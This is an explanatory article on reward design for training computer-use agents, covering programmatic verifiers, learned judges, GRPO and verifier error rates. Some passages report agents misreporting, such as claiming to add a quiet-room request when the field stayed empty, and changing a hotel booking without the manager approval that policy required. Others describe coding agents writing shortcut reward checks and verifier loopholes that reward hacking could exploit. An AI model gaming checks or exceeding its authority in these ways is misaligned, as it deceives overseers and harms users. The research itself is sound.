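# Verifier-based and learned rewards in reinforcement learning for computer-use agents

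## How reinforcement learning trains an agent to use a computer

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. It receives a plain-language instruction and a picture of the screen, and it responds with clicks and keystrokes. The model is usually a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text. A small program turns that text into mouse and keyboard events.

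Developers often begin by training an agent's model to imitate recorded demonstrations. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of imitation for agents that use a graphical user interface (GUI). Recordings capture only one version of an interface, which may later change. Errors also compound, because a wrong click can bring up a screen that no demonstration covers, where the agent makes more errors. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning adds practice, in which the agent attempts a task and receives a score called the reward. Training then changes the model to make high-reward behaviour more likely. The reward comes either from a program that inspects the machine after the attempt (a programmatic verifier) or from a trained model that judges the attempt (a learned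 reward).

Agents have improved quickly on short tasks. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 369 tasks on a real desktop, of which the best model completed 12.24% and people completed about 72%. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes an agent that trained on 40,000 tasks with checkable outcomes and scored 86.2 on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition of the same benchmark. Agents do much worse on longer tasks. The tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take a person a median of about 1.6 hours, and the best agent in its June 2026 results finished 20.6% of them.

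### One task, from instruction to terminal state

An agent might be given a workbook with twelve monthly expenses in cells B2 to B13 and the instruction "Put the total in B14 and save the file." The attempt runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that software can reset to the same starting point before every attempt. In OSWorld, the agent writes each action as a line of Python code, such as a click at given screen coordinates or a key combination. Three special actions let it wait, declare the task finished or declare it impossible. The agent receives a new screenshot after each action and continues until it declares an end or reaches a step limit, which Xie and colleagues set at 15 in their first experiments.

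A clean attempt at the workbook task takes four actions:

| Step | Action | Cell B14 on the screen afterwards | Cell B14 in the file on disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Click cell B14 | Empty | Empty |
| 2 | Type the sum formula and press Enter | Total | Empty |
| 3 | Press Ctrl+S | Total | Total |
| 4 | Declare the task finished | Total | Total |

The terminal state is the condition of files, settings and databases when the attempt ends, whether or not it shows on the screen. In this example, it is the content of the workbook on disk. If the agent declares the task finished right after step 2, the screen shows the right total but the file does not contain it.

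The saved and unsaved workbooks look almost the same on screen. *Document Modification*, a help page for the LibreOffice-based suite Collabora Office, describes a red icon that appears in the status bar while a document has unsaved changes. A LibreOffice contributor once proposed removing the icon, arguing that the save button and document title already show the same thing. A model checking the workbook's numbers could easily miss these small differences.

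Other failures are not visible on the screen. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *VeriCUA* that some operations fail without a visible warning. *OpenComputer* (2026), which builds software environments for training agents, starts from the observation that many success conditions depend on application state that screenshots do not show. Dialog boxes raise a similar problem. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual interface components, some tasks count as done only after the agent presses a button such as Apply, Save or OK.

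Whether an unsaved file counts as a failure depends on the task. Some of the OSWorld task files on Hugging Face contain a checking routine that brings the document window to the front, presses Ctrl+S and then compares the file with a reference copy. The instructions in those tasks concern things like tab stops or the font size of a slide title and never mention saving, so it seems fair not to penalize an agent for leaving the file unsaved. The workbook instruction does ask for a saved file, so an attempt that stops after step 2 fails.

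### One reward for many steps

The policy is the agent model under training, considered as a rule for choosing actions. Given the instruction $I$, the current screenshot $o_t$ and the history $h_t$ of earlier screenshots and actions, it assigns probabilities to possible next actions, and the software draws one of them. In the notation that Yang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroGUI*, use for screen agents:

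$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, h_t)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training changes. Because of the random draw, the same policy can make quite different attempts at the same task. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, with its screenshots, actions and any written reasoning.

An outcome reward is a single score for the whole trajectory, given at the end. In the simplest case it is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Epoch AI, a research organisation that reviewed OSWorld, notes that the benchmark's scoring ignores intermediate steps, so an agent is not penalised for reaching the right state by an unusual route.

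Four steps is short even for OSWorld, where the median task needs at least six actions and about 12% need more than 20, according to the same review. Agents also take more steps than the minimum. *OSWorld 2.0* reports an average of about 30 steps on the older benchmark, and an average of 318 tool calls for Claude Opus 4.7 on its own tasks.

When an attempt takes many steps, a single reward at the end doesn't show which of them earned it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Suppose the agent opens the Format menu by mistake, closes it, enters the total and saves. It receives a reward of 1, which doesn't distinguish the detour from the save. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) explains that if training simply spreads the final reward over all steps, it reinforces useless actions in successful attempts and discourages useful actions in failed ones. For example, an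 agent that types a correct formula but forgets to save is penalized for the formula as well as the omission.

Training on repeated attempts partly corrects the reinforcement of irrelevant actions. Stray menu clicks occur in both failed and successful attempts, so the updates that make them more likely and those that make them less likely tend to cancel. Pressing Ctrl+S occurs mostly in successful attempts, so training tends to make it more likely. This correction requires a large number of attempts.

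Training can work better when it gives credit to individual steps instead of one score to the whole attempt. *ClawGUI* (2026) reports an experiment on mobile tasks with a method that finds steps starting from the same intermediate state and compares what followed each one. The success rate was 17.1%, a modest gain over the 14.5% reached with one score per attempt. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) instead uses a model to score every action. A score for a step, or for how the attempt was carried out, is called a process reward.

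### Comparing attempts at the same task

An agent learns almost nothing from one more success at a task it nearly always completes, so training has to account for how hard the task is. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), does this by training a second model, typically about as large as the policy itself, to predict the expected reward. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on mathematics problems and replaced the second model with the average reward over several answers to the same question. They called this method Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Hu and colleagues identify GRPO as the dominant family of methods for screen agents that learn by live practice.

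For a computer-use agent it works like this:

1. Let the current policy attempt the same task several times, from the same starting state.
2. Give each attempt one reward.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. Divide each result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread around their mean.
5. Change the weights so that the actions in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

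The number that comes out of step 4 is the group-relative advantage. For attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$ it is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

Four attempts at the workbook task might go as follows.

| Attempt | What happened | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct total, file saved | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
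| 2 | Correct total, file not saved | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Sum misses the last month, file saved | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Lost in the menus until the step limit | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The mean is 0.25, and the squared differences from it add up to 0.75. Dividing by four gives 0.1875, and the square root of that is the standard deviation, about 0.433. Some software divides by three instead, which makes the standard deviation 0.5 and the advantages 1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on training objectives, lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate.

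Shao and colleagues designed the method in step 5 for single written answers. Yang and colleagues extended it to multi-step attempts by giving every action the advantage of the whole attempt. Each action is a string of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model writes one at a time. Training raises or lowers the probability of each token in proportion to the advantage. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved a set fraction in the favoured direction. A separate penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference copy of the model.

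If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so every advantage is 0. The standard deviation is also 0, and implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If all four attempts succeed, every reward equals the mean of 1, and the advantages are again 0. A group with equal rewards therefore provides no reward signal for updating the policy, regardless of how much computation the attempts used. On hard tasks, whole groups often fail. The drift penalty still affects the policy in these cases, but it carries no information about the task.

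Researchers disagree about whether step 4 should divide by the standard deviation. When two of four attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1. A single success has an advantage of 1.73 in a group of four and 2.65 in a group of eight. This division therefore gives extra weight to groups in which nearly every attempt had the same result. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to drop the division because of this bias, but notes that a rare success on a hard problem would then count for less, though it may be what the model most needs to learn from.

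The basic method works on desktops. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 10,858 tasks with programmatic verifiers. They used an algorithm closely related to GRPO, with the same advantage formula. The smaller of their two models improved from 54.5% to 62.1% on OSWorld-Verified.

### When the reward is wrong

This calculation assumes the rewards are correct. Suppose a model scores attempt 2 from its last screenshot, which shows the correct total, and gives it a 1. The rewards are now 1, 1, 0, 0 and the advantages 1, 1, −1, −1. Training then reinforces attempt 2, which left the file unsaved, as strongly as attempt 1, which saved it.

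That mistake is a false positive. The false positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the reward counts as successes, and the false negative rate is the share of successful attempts that it counts as failures. With invented counts for 100 attempts:

| | Counted as success | Counted as failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually succeeded | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Actually failed | 9 | 51 | 60 |

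The reward credits 9 of the 60 failed attempts, a false positive rate of 15%, and rejects 4 of the 40 successful ones, a false negative rate of 10%. Of the 45 attempts it credits, 9 are failures, or 20%. That share depends on how good the agent is as well as on the two error rates. If a weaker agent succeeded in only 20 of 200 attempts, a reward with the same error rates would credit 18 successes and 27 failures, so 60% of the credited attempts would be failures.

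Measured error rates can be higher than these. Sun and colleagues tested a vision-language model that judged OSWorld attempts in a single pass. Compared with the benchmark's checking scripts, it had a false positive rate of 27.9% and a false negative rate of 25%. Their own system, which can also open files and query databases before giving a verdict, cut false positives to 13.9%. Its false negative rate was higher, at 28.7%, because it sometimes gives no verdict and the comparison counts those cases as failures.

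A program that opens the workbook would have caught the unsaved file, but someone has to write that program. Wang and colleagues estimate that building one training task by hand, including its instruction, starting state and reward code, takes hours of expert effort. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, use a judge instead, because open-ended desktop environments rarely offer a machine-readable success signal.

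A pass-or-fail reward also ignores partial progress. Attempt 2 was one keystroke from success but gets the same score as attempt 4, which achieved nothing. *OSWorld 2.0* adds partial scores for this reason, and its best agent completes 20.6% of tasks but has a partial score of 54.8%. In training, however, partial credit can reinforce mistakes. If attempt 2 gets a reward of 0.5, the group's mean becomes 0.375. Attempt 2 is then above average, so its actions become more likely, including the decision to stop without saving. Anyone who trains a computer-use agent therefore has to decide where the reward should come from and whether to give partial credit.

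## What makes a reward verified or learned

A programmatic verifier is code that reads the state of the environment after an attempt and computes a reward from it by fixed rules. For the workbook task, the program opens the file on disk, reads cell B14 and returns 1 if the value equals the sum of the twelve expenses. A learned reward comes from a trained model. The model may be trained specifically as a judge, or it may be a general-purpose model prompted to judge whether the attempt succeeded. Both count as learned because the verdict depends on trained weights.

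Some rewards combine verified and learned parts. *Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward that checks whether the agent chose a valid type of action and then has an external language model score any typed text from 0 to 1. A reward is at least partly learned if replacing a model that runs during scoring could change the reward for the same attempt and final machine state.

The literature calls both kinds of reward "verifiers". *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines a verifier as a function from a goal and a trajectory to a score. The paper's Universal Verifier, from Microsoft, is a pipeline of language-model calls, so it is a learned reward. The term "verifiable reward" is just as loose. Hu and colleagues apply it to both executable checks and evaluator judgments.

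### Evidence, decision and trusted answer

Designing a reward involves three separate choices, which are what evidence to use, whether a program or a model judges it, and whether to compare it with a trusted answer. Programs commonly inspect the machine and models commonly look at screenshots, but other pairings are possible.

A reward can be based on the recorded trajectory, the terminal state or both. This choice matters even when the grader is always a model. Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, compared several model-based graders on 24 investment-banking tasks, using 2,464 criteria that bankers had already marked as met or unmet. One grader reads only the record of the agent's actions and tool outputs. Another reads the changes to the files, converted to text. The researchers' own grader, Gandalf, opens the files themselves. On the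 banking tasks, the grader with converted files did nearly as well as Gandalf, and the one with only the action record did worse. On a set of personal-productivity tasks, the ranking of these two graders was reversed. A likely reason is that a log of tool calls shows whether an agent sent an email but may not show whether a spreadsheet's formulas work.

Fixed rules always give the same reward for the same state, and a person can read the code to see why. A model can handle wording and layouts that no programmer foresaw, but its judgment may vary between runs. Some systems apply fixed rules to a model's output. In Sun and colleagues' system, a model gathers evidence on each requirement, and a fixed rule counts the task as a success only if every mandatory requirement is met. The reward is still learned because the rule depends on the model's findings.

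A trusted answer is a correct result that someone decided on before the attempt, such as a reference file, a target phrase or a demonstrated click. A program doesn't always need one, since it can read the score of a game without being given the best way to play. A judge can use one, as when it compares the agent's reply with a known answer.

### Ground truth is the intended success

"Ground truth" properly means whether the attempt achieved what the task intended. A checking program's output only approximates this, though researchers often treat it as the truth. Sun and colleagues use the official evaluators of their live benchmarks as "gold" labels, while noting that audits have found errors in benchmark evaluators. The 27.9% false positive rate they report for a single-pass judge on OSWorld therefore measures disagreement with scripts that may sometimes be wrong.

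*UI-Mate* (2026) describes a common safeguard for automatically built tasks. The program must return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference state in which the task is complete:

$$R(\mathcal{E}_0) = 0, \qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*) = 1$$

This tests the program in only two cases. Suppose a program for the workbook task checks only that B14 in the saved file contains a number. It returns 0 for the original workbook and 1 for the finished one, so it passes, but it also returns 1 for a workbook whose sum omits the last month. For this reason, *UI-Mate* adds a refinement stage that checks whether the program captures the instruction or merely agrees with the reference.

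People don't always agree on whether a task succeeded as intended either. Rosset and colleagues ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and they measure their system against human labels. They assume that a user would forgive rounding $5.95 to $6 but not an unrequested warranty in the shopping cart. In the banking study, two practising bankers gave the same verdict on 92.1% of the criteria, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. A reward that matched one banker perfectly would therefore disagree with the other on about 8% of the criteria.

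### Cases near the boundary

Suppose an agent has to report a price and the reference answer is $5.95. A program that compares the two answers as strings rejects "about $6", while a language model may accept it. The reference makes judging much easier, because the model only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. The reward is still learned, even though the reference answer is trusted, because a model makes that decision.

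A reward program counts as a verifier even if a coding agent wrote it. In Wang and colleagues' CUA-Gym, a coding agent writes each reward script from the task description, and the script then runs without a model. The script can contain the coding agent's mistakes, so a verified reward can be wrong. Sun and colleagues tested model-written scripts, one per task, against OSWorld's official evaluators. The scripts matched the evaluators' results on 75.9% of attempts, slightly more than the 73.4% for a judge that looked at the trajectory.

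However, it matters when the checking program is written. Sun and colleagues' system can also write a small one after the attempt has ended. Its model then chooses what to check based on what it has already seen, and that choice can change the reward for that attempt. Such a reward is learned, even though code does some of the checking.

A judge that can open the application is also a learned reward, because a model chooses what to check and interprets the result. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a model the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If it needs more evidence, the model can fetch earlier screenshots, run shell commands or Python code, or operate the application itself. In the unsaved workbook example, it could open the file on disk and find B14 empty, reading the same terminal state as a verifier.

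A judge with access to the machine can accidentally change the result it is judging. If the agent failed to save a file, for example, a judge that presses Ctrl+S while inspecting it would fix the failure it should detect. Dücker and colleagues guard against this by giving their judge a temporary copy of the agent's files and tools, so that the judge's actions cannot change the original.

### When only one correct action earns credit

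In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) train phone and web agents on 40,000 recorded steps without running any software. The model sees a recorded screenshot and proposes an action, and a rule compares it with the demonstrator's action. The action type must match. Typed text counts as a match if its word overlap with the demonstrated text exceeds 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A click must land inside a box around the demonstrated target. The rule multiplies these results, so a click outside the box makes the accuracy score zero. Accuracy makes up 90% of the reward, and correct formatting makes up the other 10%.

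The trouble is that a step often has several correct actions. A person can save a workbook with Ctrl+S, the save button or the File menu. If the demonstrator used the shortcut, an agent that clicks the button gets no credit for accuracy. The paper calls such a reward partially verifiable. In simplified form, let $\tilde{r}(s,a)$ be 1 when action $a$ in situation $s$ matches the demonstration and 0 otherwise, and let $\mathcal{A}^*(s)$ be the set of all actions that would correctly advance the task. Then

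$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = 1 \Rightarrow a \in \mathcal{A}^*(s), \qquad \tilde{r}(s,a) = 0 \not\Rightarrow a \notin \mathcal{A}^*(s)$$

A match is reliable evidence of a correct action, but a mismatch may be a mistake or a good alternative.

This reward is a process reward that code computes by comparing a proposed action with a demonstration. It is not learned, because the code applies fixed rules. It is also not a programmatic verifier, because the rules check only the proposed action and never the state it would lead to.

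Even a match is reliable only if the demonstration is correct. The paper reports errors in roughly 20% of the action types and coordinates in AndroidControl, one of its source datasets. To filter out bad steps, the researchers had another model predict each recorded action ten times and discarded steps where it agreed with the recording in fewer than 30% of tries. A vision-language model also drew the boxes around the click targets before training. The reward rules are therefore fixed during training, but they compare actions with answers that a model helped produce.

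The paper also derives how much a high match rate says about completing whole tasks. Let $J$ be the probability that the agent completes a live task within $H$ steps, and $M$ the average probability that it matches the demonstration on recorded steps. Let $\bar{\eta}$ be the average probability that it chooses a correct action other than the demonstrated one. Then

$$J \geq 1 - H \cdot C \cdot (1 - M - \bar{\eta})$$

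The factor $C$ measures how much the situations the agent meets differ from those in the recordings, and equals 1 when they are the same. The bound assumes that the recordings cover every situation the agent reaches and that every failed attempt contains at least one wrong action.

In a ten-step task with $C = 1$ and a match rate of 90%, the agent succeeds at least 80% of the time if 8 of the remaining 10 percentage points are correct alternatives. If all 10 are mistakes, the lower bound on its success rate falls to zero. We can't tell these cases apart from the match rate alone.

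In response, GUI-Libra keeps the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, which many similar training methods drop. Across saved versions of the models, the correlation between match rate and live success was 0.89 with the penalty and 0.63 without it. GUI-Libra also shrinks negative advantages, most strongly in groups where few proposals match the demonstration, because a mismatch there is weaker evidence of a mistake. With this change, a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks, rose from 39.1% to 42.6%. The paper reports that the method is sensitive to its settings.

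Neither change supplies a missing demonstration. *PRO-CUA* (2026), which uses the same kind of reward as a baseline, points out that this reward cannot score a step from a failed attempt if the step has no verified reference action. An agent that has opened the wrong menu therefore gets no guidance on how to get out.

Verifiers that read the terminal state can have a similar weakness. A program that accepts only output matching one reference file may reject a correct workbook that is arranged differently. Cui and colleagues list trouble handling tasks with several valid solutions among the main limitations of hand-written checks.

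### UI-TARS-2 as a worked example

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a ByteDance agent trained on several kinds of task, each with a different source of reward. Some tasks were small browser games. For each game, the developers wrote a short JavaScript program that reads variables such as the score, the level and the number of lives left. These programs are verifiers that read the game's state directly and need no reference answer.

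Other tasks asked the agent to find a fact by browsing. The developers started with a known answer and wrote a question that leads to it. One method takes a Wikipedia page, removes the most revealing facts about its subject and has a language model reword the rest more vaguely. The agent has to work out the answer from web pages that it sees as screenshots. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then compares the agent's reply with the known answer. This reward is learned, because GPT-4o judges whether the reply matches, even though the answer itself is fixed. The technical report nevertheless groups these tasks with the games as "deterministically verifiable".

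The most open-ended tasks covered 690 websites and had neither a checking program nor a reference answer. UI-TARS-2 itself served as the judge for these tasks, after extra training on annotated examples and reinforcement learning on single judgments. It reads the full text history of the attempt but only the last five screenshots, because the model can take only so much input. Its only information about earlier screens is the agent's own written record, which may be mistaken.

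The developers tested this judge on 300 attempts that people had labelled, and it reached an F1 score of 83.8. F1 combines precision, the share of credited attempts that really succeeded, with recall, the share of successful attempts that the judge credited. The technical report says that the false positive rate was still relatively high but gives no figure, and the rate can't be calculated from F1, which ignores correctly rejected failures. In the earlier example of 100 attempts, the reward credited 36 successes and 9 failures and missed 4 successes, which gives an F1 of 84.7 and a false positive rate of 15%. If there had been only 11 correctly rejected failures instead of 51, F1 would have been the same but the false positive rate would have been 45%.

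After training with these rewards, the agent's score on OSWorld still rose from 43.0% to 47.5%, and a manual inspection found no substantial reward hacking, meaning behaviour that earns reward without achieving what the task intended. The developers suggest that a failed attempt often contains many correct steps, so rewarding it by mistake does more good than harm, but they report no experiment that isolates this effect. The benchmark gain can't be attributed to the judge alone, because the final model blends the weights of agents trained separately on different kinds of task.

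The table places the cases by what each reward reads, how it decides and whether it has a trusted answer.

| Reward | What it reads | How it decides | Trusted answer | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program that compares the workbook with a reference copy | File on disk | Fixed rules | Reference file | Verifier |
| Game programs in UI-TARS-2 | Variables of the running game | Fixed rules | None needed | Verifier |
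| Coding agent's script in CUA-Gym | Terminal state | Fixed rules that a model wrote beforehand | Finished example, used to test the script | Verifier |
| Action matching in GUI-Libra | Proposed action only | Fixed rules | One demonstrated action | Neither: rule-based process reward |
| Browsing judge in UI-TARS-2 | Agent's reply | Trained model | Target answer | Learned |
| Judge for open-ended tasks in UI-TARS-2 | Text history and last five screenshots | Trained model | None | Learned |
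| Universal Verifier | Screenshots and action history | Trained models | None | Learned |
| Judge of Cui and colleagues | Screenshots and, if needed, the live machine | Trained model | None | Learned |

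## How verifier rewards are computed and where they err

Each OSWorld task comes with a configuration file that specifies how to prepare the machine and how to score it afterwards. Xie and colleagues divide the scoring between two small pieces of code. A getter fetches something from the machine, such as a file, a browser setting or the text in a window. An evaluator function then compares it with what the task requires. For the workbook task, the whole check would run like this:

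1. Restore the virtual machine from a snapshot, which is a stored copy of its complete state, then download the workbook and open it.
2. Let the agent work until it declares an end or reaches the step limit.
3. Carry out any post-processing, such as bringing a window to the front or reopening an application.
4. Run the getter, which copies the workbook from the virtual machine to the computer that hosts it.
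5. Run the evaluator function, which reads cell B14, compares it with the correct total and returns a score between 0 and 1.

A check can reject a correct workbook if it reads a cell's formula instead of the result. Wang and colleagues list this among the pitfalls for the coding agents that write their checks. For a cell with a formula, a spreadsheet file stores both the formula's text and the last result that a spreadsheet program calculated. By default, openpyxl, a Python library for reading workbooks, returns the text, such as "=SUM(B2:B13)", so a check that compares it with the expected total would fail. The library can return the stored result, but then it drops the formula, so a check that needs both has to load the file twice.

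If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the getter fetches the browser's cookie data and the evaluator checks that none of Amazon's remain. If the right answer changes over time, as a paper's citation count does, the getter looks up the current value on the web when scoring begins. Thirty of the 369 tasks are impossible by design, usually because the application lacks the requested feature. The agent earns the reward on these tasks only by declaring them impossible.

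### What a check costs

Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours building OSWorld, about five hours per task. Xie and colleagues estimate that writing the evaluation code took about two hours per task and setting up the starting state took about one. Few tasks could share evaluation code, so the benchmark has 134 different evaluation functions. Some applications store data in forms that are hard to read. For example, decrypting account information in the email program Thunderbird required reverse-engineering tools. After a task was written, two other people attempted it to look for unclear instructions and wrong scores.

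Many errors survived this process. Over the next 15 months, AI companies and other users reported about 300 problems. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), written by the group behind the benchmark, reports that about ten people spent two months fixing them. The group concluded that "providing reliable rewards consumes more human resources than we imagined".

Writing tasks by hand is practical for a benchmark with a few hundred of them, but training uses thousands. At five hours each, the 32,112 tasks in CUA-Gym would have taken about 160,000 hours to write by hand, or 80 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year.

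### CUA-Gym: separating the answer from the check

Wang and colleagues built CUA-Gym using coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs. Each training task needs an instruction, a starting state, a reward program and a finished example for testing that program. If the same agent builds the example and writes the reward program, the program tends to check for the steps that produced the example instead of whether the task is done.

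*Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents on electrical engineering problems, reports an evaluator error that its self-check missed. The developers had derived the reference solver and the evaluator from the same faulty function, so the two agreed and the self-check passed. They discovered the error only because three independent agents got the physics right and the evaluator rejected all three.

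CUA-Gym avoids this by dividing the work. An agent called the Orchestrator starts two virtual machines and supervises two other agents. The Generator writes one script that builds the starting state on the first machine and another that builds the finished state on the second. The Discriminator writes the reward program. It receives the instruction, some background on the task and a guide to the application. It can inspect both machines through a restricted interface but cannot open the Generator's scripts or working folder. Wang and colleagues call this separation an information barrier.

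The Orchestrator accepts a task only if all of these conditions hold:

- The script for the starting state runs without an error.
- The script for the finished state runs without an error.
- The reward program returns 1 on the finished machine.
- The reward program returns 0 on the starting machine.
- The reward program contains no forbidden pattern.

The forbidden patterns are shortcuts that coding agents take. They include returning a fixed score without inspecting the machine, giving credit merely because a file exists, and adding points after a comment such as "assume X is correct" when no code performs the check. If any condition fails, the Discriminator writes feedback and the agents try again. After five unsuccessful rounds, the system drops the task.

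The information barrier stops the Discriminator from copying the Generator's method, but both agents still read the same instruction. If they misread it in the same way, the reward program will accept the wrong finished state and all five conditions will hold. CUA-Gym therefore adds two filters.

In the first filter, several language models from different developers review each task, and only tasks approved by a majority continue. This removed about 3,100 tasks, mostly for faults in the setup, the reward or the wording. In the second filter, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempts each remaining task several times. The reward program scores every attempt, and a vision-language model separately judges the final screenshot. If the two average scores differ too much, the task goes back to the Discriminator for repair. This filter removed another 1,278 tasks that Claude either never solved or solved too easily.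 Together, the filters discarded about 12% of the tasks that had met the five conditions. A learned judge therefore helps select the verifiers, but it plays no part in computing rewards during training.

The remaining 32,112 tasks run in 110 environments, of which 16 are desktop applications and 94 are imitations of web applications such as email, chat and project management. Real websites make poor training environments because of logins, limits on traffic and content that nobody can reset. Each imitation has an interface that lets a program set the starting data and later retrieve a list of all changes. To check whether an agent renamed a chat channel, the reward program looks for the new name in that list. The imitations leave out sign-in procedures, network delays and server faults, so agents get no practice with them.

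Wang and colleagues used 10,858 of the tasks to train two models. The results below are success rates in percent. WebArena is a benchmark of web tasks whose sites did not appear in the training data.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified before | OSWorld-Verified after | WebArena before | WebArena after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters | 54.5 | 62.1 | 40.8 | 44.5 |
| 397 billion parameters | 62.2 | 72.6 | 54.0 | 56.0 |

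Before reinforcement learning, the models also learned to imitate 3,578 successful attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The smaller model scored only about 53% after that stage, so imitation doesn't explain its gain. In further experiments, the smaller model did better with 12,000 training tasks than with 3,000, and better with 3,000 than with 1,400. The largest experiments ran only once each because of their cost, so it is unclear how much the gains would vary between runs. The paper's general formula for the advantage divides by the group's standard deviation, but according to its training details, the actual runs omitted that division.

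### SCALECUA and ThinkingBox

*SCALECUA* (Lv, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also generates tasks with several agents, but one of them, the proposer, writes both the task and its verifier. A second agent checks both for ambiguous wording or faulty logic. A third acts in a live environment to test whether the goal is reachable and whether the verifier scores the outcome correctly. SCALECUA thus relies on other agents to find the proposer's mistakes afterwards, whereas in CUA-Gym the agent that writes the reward is never shown how the finished example was produced.

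SCALECUA also adapts the tasks to the model being trained. When the model fails a task, the system finds the first wrong step and splits the task into easier ones. It also combines related tasks that the model has solved into harder ones. The system produced more than 24,000 verifiable tasks, including nearly 3,000 high-quality ones for reinforcement learning. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the system reached 68.7% on OSWorld. This result doesn't show which way of writing verifiers is better, because the two projects also differ in their models and training methods.

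Microsoft's ThinkingBox applies terminal-state checks to customer service. An agent talks with a simulated customer and edits company records, and the verifier then checks the records rather than the agent's closing message. In one early test, an agent told a traveller it had added a request for a quiet room, but the field for special requests was still empty.

Sometimes the correct result is that nothing changes. *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a traveller who asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded money and marked the request as solved. A verifier that only confirmed the new room type would have counted these attempts as successes. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, the model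 left the booking and payments unchanged in all 20 attempts. Of 507 benchmark tasks, it passed 38 on all 20 attempts before this training and 107 afterwards.

### Valid alternatives rejected

A verifier can only accept the solutions its author thought of. Epoch AI found an OSWorld task that asks for rental cars available from the 10th to the 11th of next month. The check also requires a time of noon on both days, which the instruction never mentions, so an agent that picks the right dates but leaves another time in place fails.

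XLANG Lab's repairs show how many alternatives even simple tasks allow. One task is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document. The spacing of the empty line between them also changes if the user selects the paragraphs together rather than separately. In another task, the agent must join two data files, but the instruction doesn't specify what to do with the second header row. The developers had marked a third task, changing the background of the code editor VS Code, as impossible because they had not considered that an agent could install an extension.

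The developers fixed many of these checks by adding more accepted answers, which works for solutions that someone has already seen. More capable agents may find new solutions, so a check that scored earlier agents correctly can score better ones incorrectly.

Formatting causes similar errors. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a paper on diagnosing agent failures, reports a manual audit of 20 randomly chosen environments. One had a wrong expected answer, and five others had an ambiguous output format. Some checks compared output byte by byte, so they rejected answers with different spacing around a separator or a different order of fields, although the instructions specified neither. In total, 30% of the environments had one of these problems, but the sample is so small that the true share could plausibly be from 15% to 50%.

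### Unchecked faults accepted

The opposite error occurs when the verifier doesn't check something that matters. In another OSWorld task, a spreadsheet is open at 260% zoom, and the user complains that the cells are too big and asks to zoom out a little. The verifier only checks whether the zoom level has gone down. Epoch AI points out that an agent could zoom out to 10%, where the sheet is unusable, and still pass.

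Model-written verifiers have such gaps too. Wang and colleagues print the full verifier code for a task in which the agent must use the spreadsheet function TEXT to pad employee numbers with zeros to five digits. Column A contains the raw numbers, such as 42 and 1356, and the agent enters formulas in column B. The verifier checks that each formula begins with "=TEXT(", contains "00000" and refers to the matching cell in column A. It never reads the numbers in column A, so an agent that accidentally overwrote them would still receive full reward if its formulas were right.

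The test for the matching cell is also too loose. The program searches the formula for the text "A2", which also appears in "A20". Formulas that point to the empty cells A20, A30, A40, A50 and A60 would display 00000 for all five employees and score 1. An agent is unlikely to write these by accident, but CUA-Gym's tests on the starting and finished states miss the flaw because neither state contains such formulas.

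The same program presses Ctrl+S before it reads the file, as some OSWorld checks do, so it would count the unsaved attempt at the workbook task as a success.

Some faults leave no trace in the final state. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their verifiers can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive series of actions that recreates the same final state. An agent could delete a document, rebuild it from memory with one word changed, and receive the same reward as an agent that changed only that word.

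*Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, a company that sells training data, tested whether verifiers notice serious mistakes. Coding models had written 603 verifiers for the company's tasks, and all 603 gave full marks to the reference answer. The researchers then falsified the most important number in each document from 38 office tasks in fields such as finance and law. None of the 38 verifiers failed the falsified document. Twenty-five gave it full marks, and 13 lowered its score by 0.4% to 10.7%.

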